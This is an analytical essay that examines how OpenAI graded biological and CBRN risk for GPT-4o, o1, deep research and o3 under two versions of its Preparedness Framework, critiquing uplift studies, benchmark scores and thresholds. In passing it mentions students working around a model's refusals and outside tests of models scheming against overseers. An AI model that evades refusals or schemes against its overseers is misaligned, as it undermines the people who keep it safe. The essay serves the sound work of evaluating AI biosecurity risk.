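The students nominally match the person in the beta's High definition, which gives an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of basic training. But they were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general. It's hard to say which way their background skewed the result, because people who know more biology have less to gain from a model but may also ask it better questions and catch more of its mistakes.

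A bigger problem is that the two groups used different models. The experts had the helpful-only GPT-4, while the students had the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals. By one automated count, which also picked up a few technical errors, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'.

The beta called for testing the "worst known case" to establish a pre-mitigation score. The students' uplift of 0.25 points is closer to a post-mitigation result and doesn't measure how much an unrestricted GPT-4 would have helped them. For the same reason, the gap between the experts' 0.88 and the students' 0.25 doesn't show that experts benefit more from a model than students do.

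In two of the five stages, magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 scored as well as experts with only the internet. This result is relevant to access, and so to the High threshold. OpenAI's caution about comparing the two groups applies here too, but the test is worth repeating with a larger group and an unrestricted model.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, dated 8 August 2024, reports the Low score. The company had already released the model's text output by then. OpenAI justified the score in a single sentence, writing that GPT-4o does not increase the ability to create biological threats by an amount "sufficient to meet our medium risk threshold."

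OpenAI again worked with Gryphon Scientific on questions covering the five stages, and randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o trained not to refuse. OpenAI's chart has three bars for each group at every stage, so novices used the research-only version too. This fixed the main flaw in the January design and gave OpenAI pre-mitigation evidence about novices as well as experts.

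However, OpenAI explained this test in much less detail than the one in January. It put the pass rates in the chart without discussing them in the text. It did not state how many people took part, who counted as a novice, what score counted as a pass, or whether any difference was statistically significant. It also left unclear whether the people with GPT-4o could use the internet. If they couldn't, the test compared people using GPT-4o with people using the internet, and equal pass rates would not rule out uplift for someone who uses both.

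In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI gave more detail about persuasion than about biology. It cited preregistered thresholds for persuasion, reported effect sizes and said it had more than 3,800 survey participants. It described no comparable threshold for biology.

The other reported result is GPT-4o's score of 69% "consensus@10" on an automated test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. "Consensus@10" usually means that the model answers each question ten times and its most common answer counts. The test is relevant because the beta lists tacit knowledge among the kinds of help that could make a model Medium. But OpenAI gave no human score for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4o did better or worse than a working biologist with a search engine would.

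Outside evaluators did not fill these gaps. METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, examined GPT-4o's ability to act autonomously and to scheme against its overseers. More than 100 external red teamers, some with backgrounds in biology or chemistry, also probed the model for problems, but OpenAI did not cite their findings in support of the biological grade.

### A CBRN grade based on biology

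OpenAI named CBRN as one of the four categories in the GPT-4o system card, but the graded section is titled "Biological threats" and the card reports no chemical, radiological or nuclear evaluations. OpenAI still wrote that the Safety Advisory Group had recommended Low for every category except persuasion.

This falls short of the beta's sample scorecard, in which OpenAI also envisioned tests for chemical, nuclear and radiological threats. The public evidence for GPT-4o supports at most a Low grade for biology. GPT-4o was probably not much more dangerous in the other three fields, given its apparently ordinary biological results, but that is a guess based on related skills.

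### Why Low and not Medium

To reach Medium, GPT-4o would have had to give existing experts "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a known threat. OpenAI judged that it did not, and the card gives no further reasoning. The wording "sufficient to meet" allows for some uplift that was too small to reach Medium.

The beta framework leaves a gap between Low and Medium, because a model can be slightly more useful than a search engine without being meaningfully better. The sample scorecard pairs Low with "no improvement" for experts or undergraduates. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI apparently read Low more permissively, using it for anything that fell short of Medium.

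GPT-4's January results could be graded differently under the two standards. Experts using GPT-4 gained 0.88 points in accuracy. Under the sample scorecard's standard, that would count against a Low grade if the gain was real. Under the GPT-4o card's standard, GPT-4 would be Low unless the gain was large enough to be meaningful. OpenAI had written in January that it didn't know what size of effect would be meaningful, and it called for more research. Six months later, the GPT-4o card still gave no number for biology.

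A skeptic could have argued for Medium from a fair reading of the beta framework. Low still seems the more natural grade to me, because Medium required more than a detectable difference and the January study hadn't clearly detected one. But the grade rests on OpenAI's judgment, which readers can't check.

A model's overall score was its highest grade in any category, and GPT-4o was already Medium overall because its persuasive ability had marginally crossed that threshold. A Medium grade for biology would not have changed its overall score or prevented OpenAI from releasing it.

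### GPT-4o under version 2

GPT-4o would be below High under version 2. In explaining that revision, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations had so far found even its most advanced models, without safeguards, not capable enough to pose severe biological risks. That statement covers GPT-4o, whose system card had come out eight months earlier.

Of the changed clauses, the 2021 baseline is the most likely to raise a model's measured uplift, but it would probably have made little difference here. In the January study, OpenAI disqualified anyone in the internet-only groups who used generative AI, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and the AI features in search engines. Those participants therefore had something close to the tools of 2021, although around half of the students used language models every day outside the experiment and may have used some of what they had learned from them. OpenAI also found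 that the web already contained more dangerous material than it had realized, and much of that material was presumably there in 2021.

OpenAI did not say whether the internet-only group in the GPT-4o test could use chatbots. If it could, a 2021 baseline would increase GPT-4o's measured uplift. The January results suggest by how much, because OpenAI reported that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, on English text. Even if novices with an unrestricted GPT-4o gained twice as much as the experts did in January, their gain would be less than 2 points out of 10 on a written exercise. That modest gain in written accuracy is far below the High threshold, which requires help that enables novices to create a threat.

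The other changes matter even less for GPT-4o:

- **The novice.** "A basic relevant technical background" may describe the January students better than "basic training" did, since many of them evidently had more than one course. Their small measured uplift stays the same under either label.
- **Novel threats.** Version 2 no longer counts these toward High. OpenAI did not test for them in January, reasoning that models would probably speed up the search for information on existing threats first, and it reported no such test for GPT-4o.
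- **Chemistry.** Version 2 explicitly lets biological tests stand in for chemical ones. That makes the GPT-4o evidence fit the category better without adding any evidence.
- **Nuclear and radiological threats.** These no longer affect the grade, so the lack of tests doesn't either.

Version 2 doesn't specify how many novices must succeed, and this omission is harder to dismiss. Suppose OpenAI gave 25 novices the unrestricted model and none of them succeeded. The true success rate could still be as high as 11%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no successes (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). An experiment of the January study's size therefore can't exclude a success rate of 1 in 100, let alone 1 in 10,000. If High meant enabling a tiny share of novices, OpenAI could not show from such a test alone that GPT-4o was below it. It would have to argue that novices with good information still lack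 the laboratory skills and access to use it. OpenAI suggested in January that laboratory skills and access were more likely to be the bottleneck than information.

### One band below High

Version 2 puts GPT-4o in the same unnamed band as o1, which OpenAI graded Medium later in 2024. In the beta, OpenAI said it tracked gradations of risk to "get in front of escalating threats" and tailor its mitigations. A move from Low to Medium was the only warning of escalating risk on that scale before the restrictions at High took effect. Version 2 has no equivalent. It also does not discuss the capability evaluations in detail, as AI Lab Watch noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

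GPT-4o's grade was weak evidence of its risk because OpenAI had neither defined the boundary numerically nor explained the human results. Still, the 2023 beta framework required OpenAI to say publicly whether a model meaningfully helped experts with known threats. The largest uplift in the January study was for experts, and under the April 2025 version that kind of gain no longer affects a model's level.

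## o1-preview and o1, scored Medium in late 2024

In September 2024, a month after rating GPT-4o Low, OpenAI rated two new models, o1-preview and o1-mini, Medium for biological threats. Both are reasoning models, which OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI reported their results in the *o1 System Card*. On 5 December, OpenAI (2024) issued a second card with nearly the same title for the full o1, which it also rated Medium.

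The Safety Advisory Group scored the models Medium both before and after safety measures. It could have lowered the second score, since the released models refused some of the test questions, but it left the score unchanged "to err on the side of caution." This didn't delay either release, because the 2023 framework allowed OpenAI to deploy models scored Medium.

OpenAI said its Preparedness team uses "indicators," which link test results to possible risk levels. If a model meets or approaches an indicator's threshold, the Safety Advisory Group examines the data further before deciding on the risk level. OpenAI didn't publish the thresholds, so readers can see many of the scores but not how far they are from High.

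### Tests of help with planning

OpenAI reused the long written questions on the five stages from its GPT-4o evaluation. The pre-mitigation models did well on every stage except ideation and often scored significantly higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI used the pre-mitigation o1-preview to grade the answers, including its own, and checked the grading against one biosecurity expert's judgment.

Biology experts also compared the models' answers with answers written by other experts, choosing the better one for accuracy, ease of understanding and ease of execution in a laboratory. There were 44 evaluators in September and 46 in December. The table shows how often they preferred the pre-mitigation model's answer, with 50% meaning a tie.

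| Model | Accuracy | Understanding | Ease of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| o1 | 75% | 69% | 80% |

OpenAI gave no overall figures for the post-mitigation models because they consistently refused at certain stages.

The human answers set a high standard, because OpenAI drew each one from the three best that experts with internet access had written for the GPT-4o evaluations. GPT-4o's Low grade therefore looks generous. A model that ties with the best expert answers would presumably beat the average expert's, and could help an average expert a good deal. OpenAI called GPT-4o "competitive" with the experts but didn't revisit its grade.

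The evaluators made 5,575 comparisons in September, but these may cover very little material. OpenAI seems to have used one question per stage. With five questions and three expert answers to each, the models' answers would have been compared with only 15 human answers, so one unusual question could have shifted the results considerably.

In a smaller test, six biology experts spent a week working on the written questions with the pre-mitigation o1-preview. All six found it significantly useful beyond the internet and said it sped up their search. Two said it gave them information they wouldn't have found online. The experts also said it often invented citations and struggled with the details of very long protocols. In December, OpenAI described a similar test of o1, in which six experts gave much the same feedback. Neither card gives scores for the experts' answers or mentions a control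 group, so the evidence from both tests is the experts' own impression of how much they gained.

### Tests of laboratory knowledge

The September card includes three multiple-choice tests of practical knowledge. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about fixing laboratory procedures that went wrong. Cloning Scenarios has 33 about molecular cloning, a routine way of copying and combining DNA. The third, written with Gryphon Scientific, covers tacit knowledge and troubleshooting at all five stages. For each question, OpenAI collected 32 answers and scored the most common one.

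| Model | ProtocolQA | Cloning Scenarios | Tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 39.4% | 66.7% |
| o1-mini, pre-mitigation | 63.9% | 39.4% | 70.0% |
| o1-mini, post-mitigation | 67.6% | 39.4% | 66.7% |
| o1-preview, pre-mitigation | 74.5% | 39.4% | 69.1% |
| o1-preview, post-mitigation | 73.1% | 36.4% | 66.7% |

Safety training made little difference to these test scores, because it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a question about a failed experiment usually looks harmless. The released models therefore kept most of the practical knowledge that the tests measure, which supports the decision not to lower their risk score after mitigation.

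Only ProtocolQA clearly separates the new models from GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that o1-mini and the pre-mitigation o1-preview "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o on tacit knowledge, but the gap is at most 3.3 percentage points, and the post-mitigation models matched GPT-4o exactly. GPT-4o scored 69% in August on what appears to be the same test, almost identical to o1-preview's best score.

In December, OpenAI added harder tests and more human scores:

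- **Open-ended ProtocolQA.** OpenAI removed the answer choices and had 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience take the test. The median expert scored 42% and the experts' consensus 57%. The post-mitigation o1 beat GPT-4o by 8 points and the pre-mitigation o1 beat it by 6, but every model scored below the median expert.
- **BioLP-Bench.** On this published test of similar design, both versions of o1 scored 33–34%, slightly below o1-preview's 36% and the average expert's 38.4%.
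- **Virology troubleshooting.** The post-mitigation o1 scored 59% on 350 multiple-choice questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, 18 points above GPT-4o.
- **Tacit knowledge.** OpenAI added human scores to the multiple-choice test, 57% for the median expert and 80% for the consensus. Every model fell between the two. On 50 new open-ended questions taken from the careers of virologists and molecular biologists, the o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points.

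The models beat the median expert on multiple-choice questions but did worse than the median expert on open-ended ones. A person whose experiment has failed doesn't have a list of answers to choose from, so the open-ended results are probably the better guide to how useful the models would be.

OpenAI ran these evaluations on near-final versions. According to the web edition of the December card (OpenAI, 2024), the results still applied because later training of o1 brought only incremental improvements, such as better instruction following. But such changes can affect the scores. The final o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA, about 8 points more than the near-final version in the table.

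### Tests of tools, chemistry and nuclear threats

OpenAI also tested whether the models could do some of a laboratory assistant's computer work, such as finding a published genetic sequence or ordering DNA. The results were erratic. With one setup, the post-mitigation o1-preview found the sequence every time and the pre-mitigation version never did. o1-mini completed the DNA order every time with a web browser, but o1 never did. OpenAI concluded that the models couldn't yet automate such work. A model without safety training should not be worse at an innocuous search, so some of the failures probably came from the setup rather than a lack of ability.

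The September card reports no dedicated evaluation for chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. OpenAI ran some chemistry question sets but left out the results. It said it focused on biology because biological threats have the lowest barriers to entry among catastrophic risks. As with GPT-4o, it based the CBRN grade on biological evidence.

In December, OpenAI renamed the section "Chemical and Biological Threat Creation," though the only chemistry evidence it reported there came from a test of novel weapon design. It also added a section on radiological and nuclear threats. Nine specialists learned the beta's risk levels, passed a quiz on them and held 42 conversations with the pre-mitigation o1. They initially rated four conversations High, but further experts reviewed those and lowered the ratings, which left 32 Low and 10 Medium. The post-mitigation o1 scored 70% on 87 expert-level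 questions about radiological and nuclear threats and beat GPT-4o by 20 points on 222 questions about nuclear engineering.

OpenAI rated o1 Low for radiological and nuclear threats because the post-mitigation model refused every prompt that the specialists had rated Medium or High. This was less cautious than its treatment of biology, where refusals didn't lower the score, but it didn't affect o1's overall CBRN grade, which was Medium. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't assess certain steps of weapons development because it had used no classified information.

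### How OpenAI argued for Medium

Both cards summarize the biological results in almost the same words. OpenAI found that the models "can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat." It considered the risk limited because such experts already have significant expertise. It added that the models do not enable non-experts to create a threat, because doing so requires hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace.

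| Claim | Matching text in the beta | Tests that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The models help experts plan to reproduce a known threat | Medium: meaningfully improved assistance for existing experts | Written questions, comparisons with expert answers, week-long trials with six experts |
| The added risk is limited | Rationale for Medium: experts already have the expertise | None |
| The models do not enable non-experts | High, access: enables anyone with basic training | None with non-experts; tests of laboratory knowledge bear on it indirectly |
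| No claim about novel threats in either summary | High, novelty: enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector | None in September; 34 expert-designed scenarios in December |

The claim about experts is the best supported. OpenAI's written questions cover much the same kinds of help that the beta lists under Medium. The evaluators preferred the models' answers to strong human ones, and the six experts considered the model more useful than the internet alone. A controlled comparison would have been better evidence, since an expert who likes using a model may not produce a better plan with it. But Medium requires only that an expert's ability increase, and most of the evidence suggests that it did.

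### Why OpenAI did not rate the models High

OpenAI relied on its claim about non-experts to score the models below High on the access criterion, but neither system card describes a test in which non-experts took part. OpenAI had included novices in its GPT-4o evaluation a month earlier. For o1-preview and o1, it reported only model scores, expert judgments and experts' use of the models.

OpenAI's reason is plausible. Someone who has taken one biology course may have done little laboratory work, and good written advice doesn't give that person hands-on skill. Under a strict reading of the beta, which requires the model to enable practically anyone with basic training, o1 surely fell short. But OpenAI cited no experiment showing how much laboratory skill a model can replace. In September it was still developing full laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos National Laboratory and used the multiple-choice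 tests as an early indicator. It reported no laboratory results in December either.

The troubleshooting tests are also hard to reconcile with the unqualified statement that models cannot replace hands-on skills. OpenAI said that only people who have tried the protocol themselves know the answers to the questions it chose. If a model answers many of them correctly, it can supply at least some of what people normally learn in the lab. o1's scores don't establish whether that is enough for a beginner.

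Comparing the models with experts doesn't show whether they met the access condition either. A model can score below the median PhD scientist and still help an undergraduate enormously. It can also outscore that scientist on a written test without stopping the undergraduate from contaminating samples. To test this, OpenAI would have needed to give people with basic training a practical task and compare those who had the model with those who didn't.

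External scientists who tried o1-preview for OpenAI on non-malicious tasks found it significantly better than existing models at laboratory protocols. They described its protocols as thorough and "comprehensive enough for novices." But it couldn't design DNA constructs without external tools, and its chemistry advice omitted serious hazards. The comment about novices is the closest thing in either system card to a finding about them, and it suggests that the model is useful to them, though writing a clear protocol for a harmless experiment is much less than enabling a weapon. The outside testing that OpenAI listed for o1 in December didn't include the natural sciences.

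The LessWrong post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, published in October 2024, mainly criticized this gap. It accepted that o1-preview had become more useful to trained experts but argued that this doesn't show whether the model can help novices. It also argued that o1-preview was close to expert level on two of the three multiple-choice tests, which is hard to reconcile with a confident claim that the model cannot meaningfully help novices. The model trailed experts most on Cloning Scenarios, though better tools or repeated attempts might narrow the difference. The post also pointed out that OpenAI had released the model before finishing the hands-on laboratory test.

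One commenter on the post objected that gene cloning is slow and error-prone for a first-timer but not that hard, since most of the troubleshooting is already on YouTube. This makes a poor cloning score less reassuring, because a novice could get past that obstacle without the model. It also suggests that a model with a good score would add less danger than it seems to, because the same help is already available.

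OpenAI's December card addresses part of the criticism, though the company may not have had the post in mind. The new human scores and open-ended questions showed that near-expert performance depended partly on the multiple-choice format. But OpenAI still recruited no novices and repeated its claim about them unchanged. OpenAI also cautioned in the card that its evaluations give only a lower bound on risk, and that people who use a model for weeks or months might gain more than the tests captured. This caution applies most to novices, who have the most to learn.

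High would probably have been the wrong grade for o1, given its results on open-ended questions and the difficulty of laboratory work. The system cards contain good evidence for this, but their evaluations do not measure the ability that the High threshold describes.

### Whether the models could help create novel threats

The September card has no test for the beta's other criterion for High, which is enabling an expert to develop a novel threat vector. The written questions concern known threats, and OpenAI's summary explains only why the models don't enable non-experts to create biological threats. OpenAI may have considered it obvious that o1-preview couldn't design a new weapon, but if so, the classification rested on that unstated judgment.

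In December, OpenAI filled the gap by asking biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, an organization that works on national security and the life sciences, to design scenarios and assess whether the pre-mitigation o1 could help create novel threats. The experts rated 22 of the 34 scenarios Medium, 12 Low and none High or Critical. They found that o1 could effectively summarize published literature on modifying and creating threats, but they didn't find significant uplift in designing threats that were both new and feasible.

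The result supports a grade below High, with some reservations. OpenAI didn't say how many experts took part or describe a second review like the one in the nuclear test. The ratings are also hard to interpret because the beta defines Medium only for known threats. The experts presumably used the grade for scenarios in which o1 was helpful but didn't enable something new. If so, o1 gave some help with novel threats in about two-thirds of the scenarios (22 of 34). However, the experts wrote the scenarios themselves, and the share doesn't measure how often ordinary users would get such help.

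o1 performed similarly to o1-preview in most of the biological evaluations, so o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September, would probably have passed the December test too. OpenAI published the December result three months after releasing o1-preview and may not have known it sooner.

### o1 under version 2

o1 would be below High under version 2. It was scored Medium because of a finding about experts and known threats, and version 2 has no level for that combination.

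Under the April 2025 framework, High depends entirely on uplift to novices. OpenAI's argument about laboratory skills still applies, but so does its main weakness, the lack of tests with novices. The comparison with GPT-4o is no longer relevant, because the new baseline is 2021, before GPT-4o existed. On BioLP-Bench, for example, o1's gain of about 13 points over GPT-4o excludes whatever GPT-4o had added since 2021. o1's uplift over the 2021 baseline should therefore be larger than its lead over GPT-4o, but the system cards don't measure uplift to novices against any baseline.

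OpenAI stated in version 2 that none of its models yet posed severe biological risks, which includes o1, released four months earlier. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first to apply version 2, placed those newer models below High, and o1 would presumably not rank above them.

The o1 model also doesn't come close to Critical. Signature Science's experts didn't rate any novel-design scenario High or Critical, and the erratic results with simple online tasks fall far short of an automated synthesis cycle. The Signature Science test now matters only for Critical, and the radiological and nuclear tests no longer affect the classification.

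### Medium as an early warning

OpenAI said it removed the Medium level because it wasn't "operationally involved" in its Preparedness work. This is correct if it means that Medium triggered no rule. The October LessWrong post had already criticized the level for carrying no special commitments.

The December card contradicts the reading that Medium had no influence on OpenAI's work. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had strengthened its safeguards with a focus on CBRN and persuasion "given these risks recently rose to Medium." It had filtered sensitive CBRN content from training data, developed new refusal policies, stepped up its monitoring and suspension of people who misuse the models, and increased its spending on security. It planned to keep improving these measures to be "proactively prepared before models are at High risk."

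The Medium rating worked as an early warning should. OpenAI had explained in the beta framework that many of the safeguards needed at High, such as hardened security, take time to put in place. In the system cards, it also described the models' help to experts as a possible "leading indicator of future developments." OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025, ten months after it rated o1-preview Medium, so the warning gave the company useful time to prepare.

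OpenAI could reply that it needs the test results for this, not the label. Version 2 commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision, and a good safety team would notice rising scores even without a Medium level. But OpenAI can judge privately that a model is likely to cross a threshold, whereas a change from Low to Medium was public and came with an explanation of what the model could now do.

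After o1-preview reached Medium in September, the scale also could not show any further increase in risk until a model reached High. o1 received the same rating in December, despite a much larger set of tests. By April 2025, readers would have learned little from another Medium rating. A published estimate of how far each model was from High would have been more useful, and OpenAI could have provided one by releasing the indicator thresholds it already used.

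## Deep research and o3, kept below High before and after the revision

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes a report on what it finds. It ran on an early version of o3 optimized for browsing. On 25 February 2025, OpenAI rated deep research Medium for CBRN under the beta. On 16 April, one day after publishing version 2, OpenAI (2025) issued the system card for the finished o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, and classified both as below High. Of all the pairs of models, deep research and the finished o3 come closest to showing the effect of the new text alone, although the finished o3 was also more capable.

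The biological summaries in the two cards are nearly the same. OpenAI found that both models can help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which is also why it rated o1 Medium. For deep research, it added that this ability "meets our medium risk threshold." For o3, it left that clause out, since Medium no longer existed, and repeated its argument from the o1 cards that the risk is limited because such experts already know a great deal.

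Both cards also include a warning that is absent from OpenAI's summaries for o1. In February, OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats." It said this would cross the High threshold and that it expected models to do so in the near future. OpenAI repeated the statement word for word in April and credited it to the February card. Four months before the o3 card, OpenAI still said that its models did not enable non-experts, because they could not replace hands-on laboratory skills.

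The February warning doesn't match the beta's definition of High, which was still in force. That definition's access condition refers to "anyone with basic training" and a "CBRN threat." OpenAI didn't add novices and known threats to the High definition until version 2, seven weeks later. OpenAI was apparently already judging deep research by something close to the new definition, so less may have changed between the two decisions than the dates suggest.

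### The tests the two cards share

OpenAI reported results for deep research and o3 on four of the same biology tests. It plotted o3's exact scores in charts but described them in the text only relative to the human scores, so some entries below are ranges.

| Test | o1 | Deep research | o3 | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the five stages | No overall figure | Above 20% at every stage, without refusals or browsing | Above 20% at every stage, helpful-only | None given |
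| Virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | 59% | 62% pre-mitigation and 55% post-mitigation, both with browsing | Above 40% | Average 40% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions | Below 42% | 28% with browsing, 27% without | At least 42% for the helpful-only version with browsing, below 42% for the others | Median 42%, consensus 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 57–80% | 68% and 72% | 63–80% | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% |

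Neither card gives an indicative threshold for any of these tests. OpenAI was more open about cybersecurity in February, when it wrote that deep research had solved 70% of professional-level hacking challenges, enough to pass its Medium indicator but not its High one.

The virology and tacit knowledge tests do little to separate the models. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, also beat the average human on the virology questions. On the tacit knowledge test, most models beat four out of five PhD experts but not the experts' consensus. (OpenAI attributed the 68% to deep research with browsing and the 72% to the version without it, then reported a 4-point gain from browsing, so the two figures are probably in the wrong order.)

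The results on the long written questions are harder to interpret. OpenAI wrote that the test was "reaching saturation," meaning that it could no longer measure further improvement, but the only figure it gave in the text was that the unrestricted models scored above 20% at each stage. A test on which models score just over 20% isn't saturated, so the real scores were presumably much higher. The versions of o3 and o4-mini that OpenAI planned to release refused all the operational planning steps.

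ProtocolQA was the remaining test on which experts still had a clear lead in February, when deep research's best result was 28% and the median PhD scientist's score was 42%. Seven weeks later, the helpful-only o3 with browsing scored at least 42%, a gain of 14 points or more. Contamination could explain part of the gain, since OpenAI adapted the questions from a public dataset and a browsing model might find discussions of them online. In February, however, browsing had added only one point to deep research's score.

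The comparison with the median expert is also less precise than it looks. With 108 questions and a score near 42%, the standard error from the choice of questions is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 108) ≈ 0.047, which gives a 95% interval of about 9 points either way. OpenAI's intervals reflect only how much a model's answers vary when it repeats the same questions, which the company acknowledged can understate the uncertainty. A different set of questions could have put o3 on the other side of the median. The rise from 28% is more convincing because both models answered the same questions.

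OpenAI reported more biological evidence for deep research than for o3. The February card for deep research includes two benchmarks that the o3 card omits. Deep research beat the expert score of 38.4% on BioLP-Bench and scored 90% on the biology questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which o1 scored 86%. It was reasonable to drop these tests from the o3 card because models had largely mastered them, but OpenAI also left out its work with human experts.

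In February, specialists from Signature Science had used the pre-mitigation deep research model to explore 31 scenarios for designing novel threats. They found it meaningfully better than o1 because it could connect separate pieces of biological knowledge and apply them in new ways. It still couldn't produce an answer both novel and technically feasible, and no scenario reached High or Critical. Other experts, who had seen the test results and used the model briefly, judged that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat. The o3 system card includes neither expert scenario testing nor expert judgments about novices.

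### How version 2 decides a level

In version 2, OpenAI divides its tests into "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives." Scalable evaluations are automated, and OpenAI runs the whole set on every covered model before deployment. They measure proxies, such as the ability to answer questions about failed experiments, because a computer can't check whether someone has made a weapon. OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each evaluation in advance.

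Deep dives check whether the automated tests are accurate. They can include probing by human experts, laboratory studies, assessments by outside organizations and anything else the Safety Advisory Group requests. They take longer than automated tests, which OpenAI said it needs to keep up with more frequent releases.

OpenAI's staff compile the automated results into a Capabilities Report and add anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group then has three options:

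- It can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards.
- It can find that the model has not crossed one. The framework describes this option for models whose scores stayed below the indicative thresholds.
- It can ask for a deep dive before making a recommendation.

OpenAI wrote that the decision reflects both the scores and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence," including how sound the tests are. The framework doesn't specify what happens if a model passes an indicative threshold and the group still doubts that it is dangerous. Presumably the group could order a deep dive or explain why the score is misleading.

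The procedure resembles the one OpenAI had used for deep research in February. At that time, according to the deep research card, the Safety Advisory Group had to examine the data further if a score approached an indicator's threshold. Version 2 has no such rule. If a model's scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action, although OpenAI must still begin work on safeguards if the model appears likely to reach High.

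This difference could have affected o3, since OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of High. OpenAI tested o3 throughout training, created a helpful-only version and ran a final automated sweep on the models it planned to release. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and determined that o3 and o4-mini were below High in all three tracked categories. OpenAI therefore didn't have to write the Safeguards Report that version 2 requires for High models, but it said it was investing more in safeguards and harder tests.

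All four biology tests in the card are automated, and OpenAI doesn't mention a biological deep dive. The outside evaluators whose work the card summarizes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, examined autonomy, scheming and hacking. OpenAI also doesn't disclose whether o3 passed any indicative threshold for biology. If o3 passed none, the group followed the procedure exactly. Otherwise, the group relied on its own judgment and OpenAI didn't publish the reasons.

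Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objected to this silence. He argued that companies report strong results without explaining why those results indicate safety. His example was the "on the cusp" statement. OpenAI didn't explain how it had reached that conclusion or what results would change it. The objection has some force, particularly under version 2, in which OpenAI promises to publish its "reasoning for the deployment decision."

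Other developers' reports have the same problem. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' recent reports with STREAM, a framework for reporting such tests, and found that none specified what results would disprove its conclusion about a model's capabilities.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Within a week of o3's release, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a person or model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions, many based on problems from their own experiments.

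The questions often combine text and images. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, the test's creators designed them to be "Google-proof," so that a web search wouldn't easily turn up the answers. In the recommended format, a test-taker must select all the correct statements in a list and no incorrect ones, so guessing helps much less than on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

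Virologists answered questions from their own specialties that they hadn't written or reviewed, and they could use the internet. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that they averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8%. When o3 was compared with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, it outperformed 94% of them.

Justen (2025) found much the same in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which tested 27 models on eight benchmarks, with ten runs of each. o3 did about twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

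OpenAI probably learned little from the publication. In a later paper, its researchers described the VCT as an updated version of the virology test in the o3 card, so the Safety Advisory Group had already seen results on similar questions. But OpenAI's version has one correct answer per question, and the average human scored 40% on it. Readers who saw that o3 was "above the average human baseline" had little idea that it would double the experts' score on the VCT's harder format.

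### Whether o3 was already High

The case for High rests on the first half of version 2's definition, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools of 2021. The virologists with internet access scored 22.1%, and a novice with search tools from 2021 would presumably have done worse. A novice who copied o3's answers would score 43.8%, an uplift of at least 21.7 points. Nearly doubling an expert's score seems like meaningful assistance with this kind of problem.

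A guest commentary in AI Frontiers estimates that a few hundred people have trained in top virology programs, and argues that offering similar skills to hundreds of millions of chatbot users increases the chance of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. It also claims that companies set their thresholds so high that they might consider a real virologist "not concerning enough," since many virologists score below current models. It concludes that developers should build safeguards before tests show a high level of danger.

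But the definition also requires that the assistance enable novices to create a threat, and a written test can't establish that, just as it couldn't for o1. The comparison with a real virologist is misleading because most virologists who scored below o3 could still do laboratory work that a novice with o3 could not. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the VCT to assess a newer model, also treats the test as a measure of knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

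GPT-4o did better on the VCT than 53% of the experts, and o1 did better than 89%. If beating a typical virologist on these questions is enough for High, OpenAI should have given that rating to GPT-4o, which it had scored Low. Someone who finds the VCT alarming could accept this and conclude that OpenAI had been wrong since 2024. The alternative is that the test measures something useful to an attacker but well short of what the definition requires.

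Ho and Berg (2025) examined this dispute for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They reviewed the biological testing of eight AI companies and concluded that it does not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. They considered the VCT much more informative than the other common benchmarks because it covers practical knowledge that people don't write down, but they were skeptical of inferring real uplift from multiple-choice results.

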